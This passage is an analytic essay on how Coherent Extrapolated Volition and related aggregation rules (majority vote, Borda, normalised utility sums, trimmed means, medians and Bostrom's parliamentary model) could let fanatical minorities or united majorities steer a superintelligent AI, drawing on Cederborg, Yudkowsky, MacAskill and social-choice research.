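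In *The Moral Problem*, Michael Smith (1994) relies more on experience. He points out that moral argument tends to produce agreement, and takes this as a reason to expect that fully rational people's desires would converge. Moral argument has had some impressive successes, such as the near-universal condemnation of slavery. But a tendency towards agreement could still leave out a few people, who could matter a great deal if their values are extreme and non-negotiable.

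In his later lectures, Gibbard (2008) asks how people might live together on terms that none of them could reasonably reject, given that they lose the benefits of cooperation if they work at cross purposes. They therefore have a reason to cooperate even if their aims never converge. But fanatics who accept such terms remain fanatical. A hostile person would still want others to suffer, and how much the others must concede to him depends on the bargaining rules.

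Yudkowsky thought it quite unlikely that there is a single unifying moral theory for everyone to discover. So he did not expect reason alone to make everyone agree, and hoped instead that human beings are similar enough to agree on a good deal. The ideally coherent Caligula does not refute this hope, because such a person may be possible even if none has ever existed. Bob is a more serious threat to it because he is much more like us.

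### Evidence from people as they are

Psychologists have studied people who say they would never trade away something they hold sacred. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues (2007) ran experiments with 601 Israeli settlers, more than 500 Palestinian refugees and a group of Palestinian students. Participants responded to hypothetical peace deals that involved giving up something many of them considered sacred, such as land (for the settlers) or the right of return (for the refugees). Each participant read one of three versions, chosen at random: the deal alone, the deal with an added material benefit, or the deal with the enemy also giving up something sacred. Among participants who refused on principle to trade away what they held sacred, the material benefit increased violent opposition to the deal, and the enemy's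 symbolic sacrifice reduced it.

If these people had simply been holding out for a better price, the extra benefit would have made them more willing to accept. But the right kind of concession did soften them, which suggests that some values that people profess as absolute are negotiable, though not for money. It is less clear what would remain of these values after extrapolation. Some participants may have felt insulted that an enemy seemed to think he could buy them, and a delegate who bargains perfectly might not mind the insult. The experiments also measured how people reacted to a deal during a violent conflict, without years of calm reflection first.

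Studies of deliberation come a little closer to extrapolation, since they give people information and time to talk. In September 2019, James Fishkin, Alice Siu and colleagues brought 523 American voters together for a long weekend (*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, 2021). The voters read balanced briefing materials, talked in small, politically mixed groups with moderators, and questioned experts. The researchers compared them with 844 people who did not attend. Republicans and Democrats who attended moved closer together on many of the issues that had divided them most, and came to like each other better.

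David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie (2007) found nearly the opposite in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* They recruited about 60 people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. In groups of about six, all from the same city, people discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Afterward, the Boulder groups were more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, even when people gave their opinions anonymously. Members of the same group also disagreed less with one another than before.

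One obvious difference between the studies is who talked to whom. This matters for Yudkowsky's idea that the AI should extrapolate people as if they "had grown up farther together". An AI could model Bob as he would be after decades among people of every kind, or after decades among other people who hate heretics, and the two Bobs might be very different. Yudkowsky clearly had kinder company in mind. But he also refused to let programmers extrapolate people's compassion and leave out their hatred, because he thought people should make that judgement about themselves. Cederborg is similarly wary of designing the extrapolation to turn Bob into a safe person. He thinks extrapolation is difficult enough without this, and that it would be better to extrapolate Bob honestly and protect other people from him in some other way.

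Neither study shows what idealised people would want, because a weekend of discussion is very different from knowing all the relevant facts and thinking about them for a thousand years. Both studies also report how groups changed on average, whereas the worry about CEV is about the most extreme people in the world. If a method made 99.99% of people more moderate and left the rest unchanged, an average would hardly show the exceptions.

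Surveys suggest that many people are hostile to begin with. Randall cited results in which over 16% of respondents agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them, and over 20% said that they would take a punch so that someone they disliked would receive two. But agreeing to such things on a questionnaire is easy, and many of these people would presumably change their minds if they actually faced the choice.

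### How rare is rare enough?

Suppose extrapolation works so well that only one person in ten million stays fanatical. Among eight billion people, that leaves 800 fanatics. If 1% of people are fanatical today, there are 80 million of them, and extrapolation would have to change the minds of 99,999 out of every 100,000 to leave only 800. To expect fewer than one fanatic in the world, we would need a rate below one in eight billion.

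The guess that nobody would stay fanatical could still be right. Perhaps any human mind, given enough knowledge and reflection, comes to reject cruelty, just as anyone who understands arithmetic comes to accept that 7 + 5 = 12. Then there would be no exceptions, however many people the AI extrapolated. But there is little evidence for such a law of human nature, and a strong tendency towards kindness would still allow exceptions. Someone who is 90% confident in the law should still allow a 10% chance that hundreds of people, or many more, would stay fanatical.

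How much that matters depends on the aggregation rule. In a simple majority vote, 800 fanatics among eight billion people would almost never change the result. If the AI drew one person at random and did whatever she wanted, it would have a one-in-ten-million chance of drawing a fanatic. If everyone had a veto, a single fanatic could block everything.

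## Majority votes and summed preferences

The simplest way to stop 800 fanatics among eight billion people from getting their way is to hold a vote. Even if they tipped a very close vote, they would only be choosing between two options that each already had the support of about half of humanity.

The meaning of majority rule is less obvious with more than two options. Voting theorists often use the *Condorcet criterion*, which requires a procedure to choose any option that would beat each of the others in a one-on-one vote. Sometimes no option does. Suppose a third of the voters prefer tea to coffee to milk, a third prefer coffee to milk to tea, and the rest prefer milk to tea to coffee. Then tea beats coffee, coffee beats milk, and milk beats tea.

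In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg applies the Condorcet criterion to his 51% majority, who agree about everything and would mildly enjoy it if the AI hurt the other 49% as much as possible. Hurting them beats every alternative by 51 to 49, so an AI that satisfies the criterion has to do it. Under this rule, nearly half of humanity is as powerless as a tiny group of fanatics would be.

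Choosing at random would not necessarily help the 49%. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes a procedure called maximal lotteries, which spreads the probability over several options when majority preferences form a cycle, as they do with the drinks. But when one option beats every other by majority vote, it gets all the probability.

In ordinary politics, persecuting 49% of the population could start a civil war, and people who barely care about it won't risk one. Cederborg argues that a sufficiently powerful AI could carry out the persecution without the majority giving up or risking anything.

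The example depends on the 51% agreeing about everything. If each of them also wanted land for herself, the victims could back a plan that hurts nobody and gives most of the land to two of the 51, and it would win by 51 to 49. The rest of the majority could then make those two a better offer, and the victims could reply with another. There may be no option that beats all the others, in which case the criterion doesn't require the AI to hurt anyone. Cederborg suggests that extrapolation could make complete agreement more common, for instance if many people value having the same values as the majority.

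A higher threshold, such as two thirds or unanimity, would protect more people but make it easier for a few to block everything. If delegates bargained as if a lottery would settle the vote, this majority would back down, but hostile people would gain leverage.

A rule that uses people's full rankings can also protect the 49%, but whether it does depends on which other options are on the list. Under the *Borda rule*, each voter gives an option one point for every option she ranks below it. Suppose 100 people rank three options for an AI: hurting the 49 as much as possible, leaving them alone, and ending the world painlessly. The 51 rank them in that order. The 49 most want to be left alone, and would rather the world end than suffer that much. Leaving them alone gets 149 points, hurting them gets 102, and ending the world gets 49. But if we replace the end of the world with a slightly milder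 way of hurting the 49, which everyone ranks second, then hurting them as much as possible wins with 102 points, the milder way gets 100, and leaving them alone gets 98.

This rule has some practical relevance to today's language models. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* shows that, in an idealised setting, the scoring functions that developers train on human feedback rank responses exactly as the Borda rule would. Many developers first keep only the majority's answer to each comparison. The scoring function then ranks responses by how many one-on-one contests they win, which would put hurting the 49 at the top of both lists.

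### Putting everyone on one scale

A majority vote ignores how much the victims mind, but an AI that maximised the sum of people's utilities would leave them alone if they stood to lose far more than the majority stood to gain.

To add up people's preferences, the AI would first have to put them on a common scale. In the discussion of *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013), a LessWrong post about the limits of combining preferences, Yudkowsky asked what would go wrong if an AI added people's utility functions and ignored scaling. Several people replied that this could create a *utility monster*, a person whose utilities are so large that satisfying him outweighs what everyone else wants. One of them pointed out that the way utility is measured could make an ordinary person a utility monster. Yudkowsky suggested imagining an auction in which everyone has the same amount of money to spend.

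One way to give people equal budgets is *range normalisation*, which sets each person's worst option to 0 and best to 1. Another is *variance normalisation*, which rescales each person's utilities so that their variance, the average squared distance from that person's mean, is the same for everyone. MacAskill and colleagues compare the two as ways to combine moral theories that have no common scale, and favour variance normalisation.

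They object that range normalisation gives too much power to theories that divide everything into two categories. In an example much like Doug's, Sophie can save her family from a murderer by lying. She has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory on which the worst possible act forces ten billion people to live in agony, and 1% in an absolutist theory that classes every act as either permitted or forbidden. Range normalisation makes the lie as bad under absolutism as ten billion lives of agony are under utilitarianism. It therefore implies that Sophie should tell the murderer the truth, even if her credence in absolutism is only 0.000001%.

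The same thing can happen with people. Suppose one zealot in a hundred thinks that all worlds containing heresy are equally terrible and that all other worlds are equally good. The other 99 can imagine far worse things than a ban on heresy, so each of them loses only 0.5% of the distance between their worst and best worlds if heresy is banned. The zealot gains his full range, which counts as 1, while the others lose a total of 0.495, so the AI bans heresy. He would have much more trouble getting the AI to torture heretics, because each victim would lose almost her full range and two victims would usually outweigh him.

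Removing an option that nobody would have chosen can reverse such a decision. Suppose the AI takes the worst horrors off the list and, for each of the 99, the distance between the best and worst remaining worlds shrinks to a quarter of what it was. Each of them now loses 2% of her range under a ban, or 1.98 in total, and heresy stays legal. In the 2013 discussion, commenters cited a theorem by Ehud Kalai and David Schmeidler which implies that any continuous way of normalising utilities can produce such reversals. Yudkowsky was not very troubled by this. In his auction, people might reasonably spend money to prevent an option as well as to bring one about, so removing the option would leave them more to spend on other things.

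### How one person could outvote eight billion

Variance normalisation limits the power of the absolutist theory, but it can give enormous power to someone who cares about only one outcome, such as Bob, who wants a 100-metre statue on the Moon.

Suppose there are *n* equally weighted options. Bob assigns 1 to his statue and 0 to everything else, so his mean is 1/*n* and his variance is (*n* − 1)/*n*². To raise the variance to 1, the AI divides his utilities by their standard deviation, √(*n* − 1)/*n*. The gap between the statue and everything else is then *n*/√(*n* − 1), or about √*n* when *n* is large.

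Now suppose Steve likes half the options and dislikes the other half. If he assigns 1 to each option he likes and 0 to the rest, his variance is 1/4, so the AI doubles his utilities. His gap is 2, however many options there are.

With 100 options, Bob's gap is just over 10, so he narrowly outvotes five people like Steve, even if they all dislike the statue and agree on an alternative. With a million options, he outvotes 500 of them. In general, he outvotes *m* such people once *n* is more than about 4*m*². Outvoting eight billion people takes about 2.6 × 10²⁰ options. Under range normalisation, Bob's gap and Steve's are both 1, so any two people like Steve can outvote Bob.

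One of MacAskill and colleagues' arguments for variance shows why this happens. They imagine that every theory starts indifferent between all the options and gets the same amount of credit to spend on moving away from indifference. With variance as the measure, moving an option a distance *d* from the mean costs *d*². Steve spends 1 on each option and moves each by 1. Bob spends nearly all his credit on the statue and moves it by about √*n*. This might be fair over a long series of decisions, since most of them would not involve the statue and Bob would have no say in those. But if the AI chooses once from all possible futures, the statue is one of the options.

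Cederborg mentions two other normalisations with the same problem. One equalises people's average distance from their median option. This makes Bob's gap *n* instead of √*n*, so slightly more than sixteen billion options would be enough for him to outvote everyone.

Bob's power does not depend on malice. If other people suffer in half the options, a sadist who likes all of those and dislikes the rest has a gap of 2, which gives him no more influence than Steve. But if he would accept only one exact arrangement of suffering, he would have as much power as Bob. Cederborg finds it hard to predict what such an unusual person would ask for, but thinks harm to others is certainly possible.

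Bob could also have rivals. If another man cared only about a 50-metre statue, his gap would be the same as Bob's, and the tie would go to whichever statue the other eight billion people disliked less.

### Does it matter how the AI counts options?

The number of options depends on how finely the AI divides them. MacAskill and colleagues give an example in which two theories have the same variance, 54, across four options. Splitting one option into two versions with no morally relevant difference changes the variances to 59.2 and 66.2, so the theories need rescaling.

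The proposed solution is to give each option a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. If an option is split in two, the parts share its weight. If Bob's statue has weight *p*, his gap is 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)). When the statue's weight is one in a hundred, Bob can outvote five people like Steve, and splitting the other options into billions of pieces won't help him.

Cederborg thinks that no way of counting would stop Bob, because Steve would always have many options close to his best and many close to his worst. He gives the example of successor AIs in which each person's delegate gets between 0 and 10²⁰ votes. With just two delegates, there are more than 10⁴⁰ possible designs.

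But many good options can still be a small share of the total. Perhaps nearly all possible futures are lifeless, and Steve likes only one in a trillion. His gap would then be about a million instead of 2, and Bob would need a correspondingly larger one. If *q* is the share of options that Steve likes and both shares are small, Bob outvotes about √(*q*/*p*) people like Steve. He outvotes eight billion of them if there are about 6 × 10¹⁹ futures that Steve likes for every one that Bob likes. Steve would hardly care about small changes to the landscape of his ideal world, and there are easily that many ways to arrange the stones on a beach. So Cederborg is probably right if the AI gives every distinguishable future the same weight.

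The AI could instead treat all those beaches as nearly the same option and make them share one weight. Researchers have studied a similar method for language models, where the same answer may appear in a dozen wordings. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) requires that the scoring function barely change when a near copy of an existing response is added. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes a way to achieve this, which weights each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closer to it than to any other. Somebody still has to decide which responses are close to each other.

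People like Steve would happily count statues of 99 and 100 metres as one option, but people like Bob never would. The mathematical guarantee behind the method also assumes that preferences change gradually between similar responses, and Bob's do not. If the AI lumped all tall statues together, it would take away most of Bob's power but also misrepresent what he wants.

A very long list of options can let Bob outvote the rest of the world, but merging too many options causes a different problem. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer to normalise only over the options available in a particular decision. If there are just two, such as hurting the 49% or leaving them alone, everyone who prefers one to the other scores the two options 2 apart under variance normalisation and 1 apart under range normalisation. A slight preference then counts as much as a desperate one, so the sum is a head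 count and the 51% win again.

### Discarding the extremes

Statisticians have a similar problem with averages, because one extreme number can change an average a lot. They often leave out the most extreme numbers or use the median instead. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) adapts both methods for someone who is unsure which moral theory is right.

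Szabo and colleagues define fanaticism as a property of aggregation rules. In terms of people instead of theories, a rule is *k-fanatical* if, whatever the options are and whatever the other people want, one can always add a group that makes up at most a share *k* of the population and whose ranking of the options becomes the collective ranking. So a rule isn't fanatical just because one person can break a tie between two equal camps. Szabo and colleagues prove that adding up utilities is *k*-fanatical for every *k*, however small. The same is true of choosing the option whose lowest score is highest, since one person can determine the result by giving low enough scores.

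Their *highest k-trimmed mean* drops the highest and lowest scores for each option, up to a share *k* at each end, and chooses the option with the best average of the remaining scores. Only groups larger than *k* can dictate the result in this way. The *highest median* chooses the option with the best middle score, and no group smaller than half can dictate the result. Both rules take scores that are already on a common scale, but they would also help if the AI had chosen a bad one. Under variance normalisation, for example, Bob's enormous score for his statue would be among the first dropped.

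Suppose 100 people are deciding whether to let a religious minority worship. Ninety-nine of them, including the worshippers, rate allowing it 11 and banning it 10. The remaining person, a zealot, rates allowing it −10,000 and banning it 10.

| Rule | Allow worship | Ban worship | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | −89.11 | 10 | Ban |
| 5% trimmed mean | 11 | 10 | Allow |
| Median | 11 | 10 | Allow |

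Averaging the scores selects the same option as summing them, so the zealot gets his way. The trimmed mean drops the five lowest scores for each option, including his −10,000, and the median is the same whether he gives −10,000 or −10.

Medians also appear in research on how far one person can distort the training of a language model. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) consider people who lie about their preferences to get their way. They show that under one method, which maximises the average utility of the *k* people who give feedback, a single liar can bring that average down from nearly the maximum to nearly zero by exaggerating a preference about something none of them cares about. They also prove that a method that never rewards lying achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/*k* of the best possible total, which is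 1% for 100 people. With further assumptions about which behaviours the model can learn, they find that a method based on medians leaves little incentive to lie and comes close to the best total when there are enough people and enough data.

Lying would not work on an AI that knows what people really want. But someone who sincerely had the preferences that a liar reports would change the result as much as the lie would if it were believed. The AI would also count that change as a success, because his satisfaction would be part of the total.

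*Robust Sparse Voting* (2022) puts an exact limit on each person's influence when the result is a single number, such as a score. The rule chooses the number *z* that minimises *z*²/(2*L*) plus the sum of the distances between *z* and each voter's score. Adding one voter can then move the result by at most *L*. If *L* is 0.01, five fanatics can move it by at most 0.05, however extreme their scores are. However, the result stays near 0 unless many people want to move it. With the same *L*, raising it to 1 requires at least 100 more voters with scores above 1 than below 1.

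These rules limit a victim's feelings as much as a fanatic's, just as a head count helps neither the vegans nor the persecutors. Suppose the 100 people are deciding whether the AI should torture one of them. The other 99 give 11 to torturing her and 10 to leaving her alone. She gives −10,000 to torture and 10 to being left alone. These are the same numbers as in the vote on worship, so the results are the same too. The AI leaves her alone if it uses the average, which let the zealot ban worship, and tortures her if it uses the trimmed mean or the median, which stopped the zealot.

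Applying the median to one question at a time could even make everyone worse off. If the AI asked the same question about each of the 100 people in turn, and the answers always followed the same pattern, it would torture all of them. Each person would gain 99 units from the torture of the others and lose 10,010 from her own.

Adding up utilities doesn't reliably save the victim either. It saves her in this example because the others gain so little from her torture. If each of them gained 102 units instead of 1, the total would favour torturing her. Among eight billion people, a gain of about a millionth of a unit each would be enough.

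Szabo and colleagues acknowledge that if one moral theory has more than half of a person's credence, the median ignores all the others, however high the stakes are under those theories. For a population, this again lets a united majority of 51% do whatever it likes to everyone else. Szabo and colleagues therefore lean towards a trimmed mean with a moderate *k*, as a compromise between ignoring the stakes and letting them alone determine the result.

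The compromise depends on how many people the AI ignores. With a 5% trimmed mean, the zealot would get his way if five others felt as he does, and six victims could stop the AI from torturing them, but five could not. Among eight billion people, 5% is 400 million. The AI could trim far less and still ignore 800 fanatics, but it would then also ignore the scores of any 800 people whom everyone else wanted to hurt.

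## Negotiation with a random dictator as the fallback

The version of CEV that Yudkowsky describes on Arbital lets people who are about to lose a vote try to offer the majority something it wants more than winning. It uses a model that philosophers designed to handle one person's moral uncertainty.

In a short blog post, *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?* (2009), Nick Bostrom sketched a way to decide what to do when unsure which moral theory is true. A person imagines a parliament to which each theory sends delegates in proportion to how probable she thinks the theory is. The delegates bargain for one another's support on various issues and then vote, and she does what the parliament decides. Bostrom, who was working on the problem with the philosopher Toby Ord, called the parliament a metaphor that seemed roughly right.

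In his example, she gives 90% to egoism, the view that she should look after herself, and 10% to total utilitarianism, the view that she should maximise everyone's happiness. He expects the utilitarian delegates to give up their influence on most issues in return for influence on the one they care about most. She might then donate some of her income to research on existential risks and otherwise live selfishly.

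If the option with the most votes simply wins, 90 egoists have no reason to offer ten utilitarians anything. Bostrom therefore added an "extra trick" in which the delegates act as if a lottery will settle the vote, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. Ten votes out of a hundred then seem to carry a 10% chance of winning, and the egoists will concede something to avoid that risk.

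Suppose ten friends are planning a holiday. Six want to go to the mountains and four to the sea. Each assigns a value of 1 to her favourite, 0 to the other group's favourite and 0.8 to a lake. In a majority vote, the six choose the mountains. If everyone thinks a lottery will decide, the six expect 0.6 without a deal and the four expect 0.4. All ten would rather have the lake for certain, so they vote for it.

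### A lottery that never takes place

In Bostrom's parliament, the option with the most votes always wins, although the delegates think the winner is drawn by lot. The lake still wins among the friends, because it gets all ten votes. But if the lake were worth only 0.5 to the six, they would turn it down, each group would vote for its favourite, and the mountains would win six to four.

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, worked the idea out in more detail. They allow delegates to trade votes, propose new options and agree on compromises before each vote. They first describe a real lottery, then point out that it would sometimes select an option that hardly anyone supports. They recommend Bostrom's arrangement instead, in which the delegates expect a lottery but the most popular option wins. Members of a real parliament would eventually notice the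 deception, but imaginary delegates can be assumed not to.

In voting theory, "Random Dictator" is the procedure of drawing one voter at random and doing what she wants. Newberry and Ord say that the arithmetic of their model is similar but the name is misleading, because their delegates bargain first and may all vote for a compromise. Their objection is fair when the delegates reach a deal. If they don't, each votes for her own favourite and expects the outcome to be chosen as if by a random dictator. That expected outcome is the fallback in their bargaining, even if the parliament never appoints a dictator. In the discussion of *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a LessWrong attempt to make the model precise, one commenter called this lottery over everyone's favourites a "fairly natural disagreement point".

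The model's main attraction is that majorities have to bargain with minorities. Newberry and Ord illustrate this with Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Of her 100 delegates, 40 care only about human welfare and want the pie, which she would enjoy most. Another 30 care about pigs but not clams and want the linguine. Ten care about all animals and want the curry, and the other 20 represent an absolute rule against pork, which permits the other two dishes. If the delegates voted without bargaining, the pie could easily win with 40 votes. But 60 delegates strongly oppose the pie, ten strongly oppose the linguine, and nobody strongly opposes the curry, so Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to settle on the curry.

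They also thought that the model would resist fanaticism. A theory's power depends on its number of delegates, so it can't gain influence overall by treating more decisions as matters of life and death. And because every vote seems to carry some chance of winning, even a large majority will make concessions until the lottery contains no ballots that "they would strongly want to avoid being drawn". This encourages compromise, but it also rewards anyone whose ballot other people would dread.

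### From theories to people

Yudkowsky's Arbital page replaces the theories in Bostrom's model with people. His original text doesn't mention the lottery, but it refers to Bostrom's model, which includes one. In the resulting proposal, which Cederborg calls *parliamentary CEV*, delegates for billions of extrapolated people negotiate and vote as if a lottery will decide the outcome, but the AI does whatever gets the most votes.

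In Cederborg's version, the delegates vote only once, on what kind of successor AI to build. Newberry and Ord had found that a parliament that votes on one issue at a time can get caught in a cycle, like the one with tea, coffee and milk, and can make a series of decisions that every delegate likes less than some other series. A single vote on everything avoids both problems, but they thought it would be far too complex to give a person any practical guidance. A superintelligent AI might manage it, but the delegates would then be choosing among all possible futures, including the worst ones.

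### Cederborg's argument

*A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* sets out the argument as a thought experiment with these premises:

1. A few people consider everyone else a heretic and sincerely want the AI to hurt all heretics as much as possible. Cederborg calls this outcome the maximum punishment.
2. These fanatics would trade a small chance of the maximum punishment for a large chance of a lesser one.
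3. Each person's delegate represents her perfectly and has to bargain as if each option's chance equalled its share of the votes.
4. Most heretics would rather face a large chance of the lesser punishment than a small chance of the maximum one.

The fanatics' delegates will vote for the maximum punishment unless they get a better offer, because even a few votes seem to give it some chance of winning. The heretics' delegates have to take that chance seriously, and they can remove it only by making an offer. So most of the heretics' delegates agree to vote with the fanatics' delegates for the lesser punishment, which wins easily with nearly all of its votes coming from delegates of the people it will hurt.

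The lesser punishment can be arbitrarily bad, as long as the AI can think of something far worse. In Cederborg's example, the AI creates 10¹⁵ minds for each heretic, designed so that the heretic cares about them as much as possible. It then subjects them for 10¹⁵ subjective years to the most horrific treatment the heretic can comprehend.

Bostrom had seen a related problem with bargaining. In a comment quoted in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, he wanted to stipulate that delegates don't engage in blackmail, though he hadn't fully specified what this ruled out. Commenters there also discussed Yudkowsky's worry that delegates could threaten to vote against something important unless the others made concessions. But Cederborg's fanatics are not blackmailers, because they would vote for the maximum punishment even if nobody could offer them anything.

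In reply to a commenter who doubted the result, Cederborg described a version in which half of the heretics would convert if it saved them from punishment. The fanatics offer to spare this half if they vote for a plan that hurts the other half as much as possible, within certain limits. The would-be converts can remove the risk to themselves only by accepting, and together with the fanatics they have a majority.

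He also imagined two animal-rights activists, Todd and Jeff. Todd opposes all suffering. Jeff says he does too, but he really wants other people to have the right morality, and he assumes that they would protect animals if they knew the facts. When he learns that most people would still eat meat after learning and reflecting, he wants them punished. Yudkowsky had hoped the parliament would protect animals through people like Todd. According to Cederborg, one Jeff would have far more power in it than a large number of Todds.

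In a note he added to the Arbital page in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that the criticism was more than enough reason not to use a random dictator as the starting point for negotiations. He added that anyone who can't reliably see this problem, "potentially including Eliezer", isn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV, though he doubted that unenhanced humans should try in any case. Cederborg later argued in *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)* that there was no particular reason to think someone was bound to discover the flaw.

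### How much could the fanatics demand?

In his note, Yudkowsky supposes that 1% of people would create Hell for everyone else, and that Hell is 100 times as bad, compared to nothing, as Heaven is good. He concludes that the 1% "can steal the entire future".

To see why, let *e* be the fanatics' share of the population. The others get 1 from their best outcome, 0 from nothing, and −*H* from what the fanatics would choose. If the negotiations fail, the lottery is worth

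(1 − *e*) − *eH*

to the others. With *e* = 1% and *H* = 100, this is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01. Getting nothing is worth 0, so they would rather surrender the whole future to the fanatics than take part in the lottery.

This assumes that the others all have the same best outcome. If they don't, the lottery is worth even less to them. For example, if the future one ordinary person would choose is worth only 0.5 on average to the others, the lottery is worth 0.495 − 1 = −0.505.

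With a shared best outcome, the others would surrender everything once *H* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*:

| Fanatics | The others would surrender everything if *H* exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 |
| 1 in a million | 999,999 |
| 1 in 8 billion | 7,999,999,999 |

*H* describes the gambles that one person would accept, so it makes sense without a common scale for different people's utilities. If a woman would choose a one-in-a-million chance of Hell and an otherwise certain Heaven over nothing, her *H* is below 999,999.

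*H* also does not measure how strongly the fanatics feel. Newberry and Ord were right that a delegate can't gain power just by caring more, and the fanatics' power comes from how much everyone else dreads what the fanatics want.

The others may still concede a lot when *H* is below the threshold. Suppose the value they place on a share of the future is proportional to its size. They would then give up a share of up to *e*(1 + *H*) to avoid the lottery. If *H* is 0, this is *e*, the fanatics' share of the population. If 1% are fanatics and *H* is 50, they would give up as much as 51%. But with an *H* of 100, 800 fanatics among eight billion people could extract at most about 0.001% of the future, which is 101 times their share of the population but a loss the others would hardly notice.

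A very small group therefore needs a very large *H*. Cederborg's post mentioned a "tiny number" of fanatics. A commenter compared the argument to Pascal's mugging, in which a minuscule chance of an enormous harm dictates what someone does. Cederborg replied that one person in a hundred, or even in a thousand, is not that kind of probability, and that perhaps he should not have written "tiny number".

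### What the others would pay and what they would have to pay

These sums give the most that the others would concede, but they may reach an agreement by conceding much less. Yudkowsky doesn't discuss in his note where between the two sides' limits the agreement would fall. That depends on how the delegates bargain, which Bostrom left open.

Commenters on *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* suggested Nash's rule of maximising the product of everyone's gains. One noted that larger groups get more weight if the product includes every delegate separately.

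Neither Cederborg nor Yudkowsky applies this rule to fanatics, but it is easy to do for 100 people, one of whom is a fanatic. Let *H* be 50, so the other 99 would give up at most 51% of the future. The fanatic assigns 1 to Hell for the others and 0 to their best outcome. If the talks fail, he expects 0.01. What he will accept instead depends on how much he would value having the whole future to himself without the Hell:

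| Value to him of the whole future without Hell | Smallest share he would accept | Share under Nash's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 2.5% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 10.4% |
| 0.02 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 100% | No deal |

The top row describes a man who would be just as happy with riches as with Hell. He gets a share slightly larger than his share of the population, although the others would have given him 51%. The less he cares about anything except Hell, the larger the share he needs and gets. This fits Cederborg's remark that a man who wants everyone else punished, but would give this up for a bonus such as extra resources, gets a larger bonus the more hateful he is. In the bottom row, though, he is so hateful that he would refuse any share the others are willing to offer.

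Nash's rule protects the others only up to a point. If the fanatic values the whole future at 0.5, he gets all of it once *H* reaches about 9,800. A rule that let him make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer would give him everything once *H* reached 99, as Yudkowsky feared.

### Fanatics who will not settle

The bottom row of the table suggests that the most extreme fanatics might get nothing from bargaining. Cederborg's second premise, that his fanatics would accept a lesser punishment, excludes these people.

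Suppose the lesser punishment is worth *f* to the fanatics, on a scale from 0 for the heretics' best world to 1 for the maximum punishment. If the talks fail, the fanatics expect *e*, so they will accept the lesser punishment only if *f* is greater than *e*. Let *c* be its cost to the heretics, as a fraction of the distance from their best world to the maximum punishment. If the talks fail, they expect to lose a fraction *e* of that distance, so they will accept only if *c* is less than *e*. A deal therefore requires

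*c* < *e* < *f*.

For example, if the lesser punishment satisfies the fanatics half as much as the maximum and harms the heretics a thousandth as much, then *f* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.001. The two sides can then make a deal as long as the fanatics are between 0.1% and 50% of the population.

If the fanatics want exactly the reverse of what the heretics want, *f* and *c* are always equal, and no deal can benefit both sides, however many fanatics there are. Yudkowsky's definition of spoilants begins with people who want to invert others' utilities, but someone who inverted them perfectly would have nothing to gain from negotiation. Cederborg's fanatics can make a deal because the two sides value the lesser punishment very differently. If the fanatics care mainly that heretics burn, they may not care much how hot the fire is, whereas the heretics will care a lot.

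Without a deal, the fanatics vote for the maximum punishment. If the lottery is only assumed, they lose the final count as long as the others agree on something. Otherwise, 80 million fanatics voting for one plan would beat eight billion votes scattered among private utopias, but the others have strong reason to compromise with one another. If the lottery is real, the fanatics win with probability *e*, which is 1% for 80 million people and one in ten million for 800.

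So a hostile fanatic who refuses every substitute can do great harm in a parliament that actually draws lots, but almost none in Bostrom's. A fanatic who wants something terrible but will settle for less gains the most, and he does well in either parliament because he gets his deal before anyone counts the votes or draws the lots.

In Bostrom's parliament, the heretics are giving in to a danger that doesn't exist, because they are the 99% and would win by 99 to 1 if they refused to bargain. It is also odd that delegates for people who know everything the AI knows don't know how their own votes work. Telling them might not change how they bargain, since Cederborg says that the delegates *must* act as if there were a lottery, and they could do so without believing in it. If they stopped following that rule, the majority would no longer need to bargain, and Cederborg's united 51% could again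 do whatever they liked to the rest.

The majority could also make its power permanent. A commenter on *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* reported that participants in two workshops in Boston had considered a parliament that could build a successor AI to represent only some of its members. Those members would vote for the successor and the rest against it, and none of the voting systems they tried reliably prevented this. Another commenter thought the assumed lottery might help, because delegates would want to ban such proposals before they knew who would be left out. The problem matters for parliamentary CEV because its delegates are voting on a successor AI.

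Other repairs would keep the bargaining but change the fallback or, as Cederborg suggests, stop the AI from counting certain preferences about other people.

### Is the worst so much worse than the best?

The fanatics' leverage depends on a large *H*. The argument in Yudkowsky's note therefore requires most people's utilities to have *negative skew*, which means that an enemy can harm them far more than a friend could help them with the same resources. In his example, the enemy can produce −100 with the resources a friend would need to produce +1.

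The reader who guessed in 2026 that nobody's extrapolated values are fanatical also doubted this condition. In evolved creatures, the worst suffering is far more intense than the greatest happiness. But the future could be full of minds designed for their welfare, and the reader thought, without being very confident, that happiness and suffering would probably be roughly symmetric in those minds. If so, introducing some suffering as part of a bargain would be less bad.

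Symmetry would make a big difference. If *H* is 1, the lottery is worth 1 − 2*e* to the others, so they would give up at most 2*e* of the future to avoid it. Fanatics who made up 1% of the population could then get at most 2% of the future, or a punishment that the others considered no worse than losing that much.

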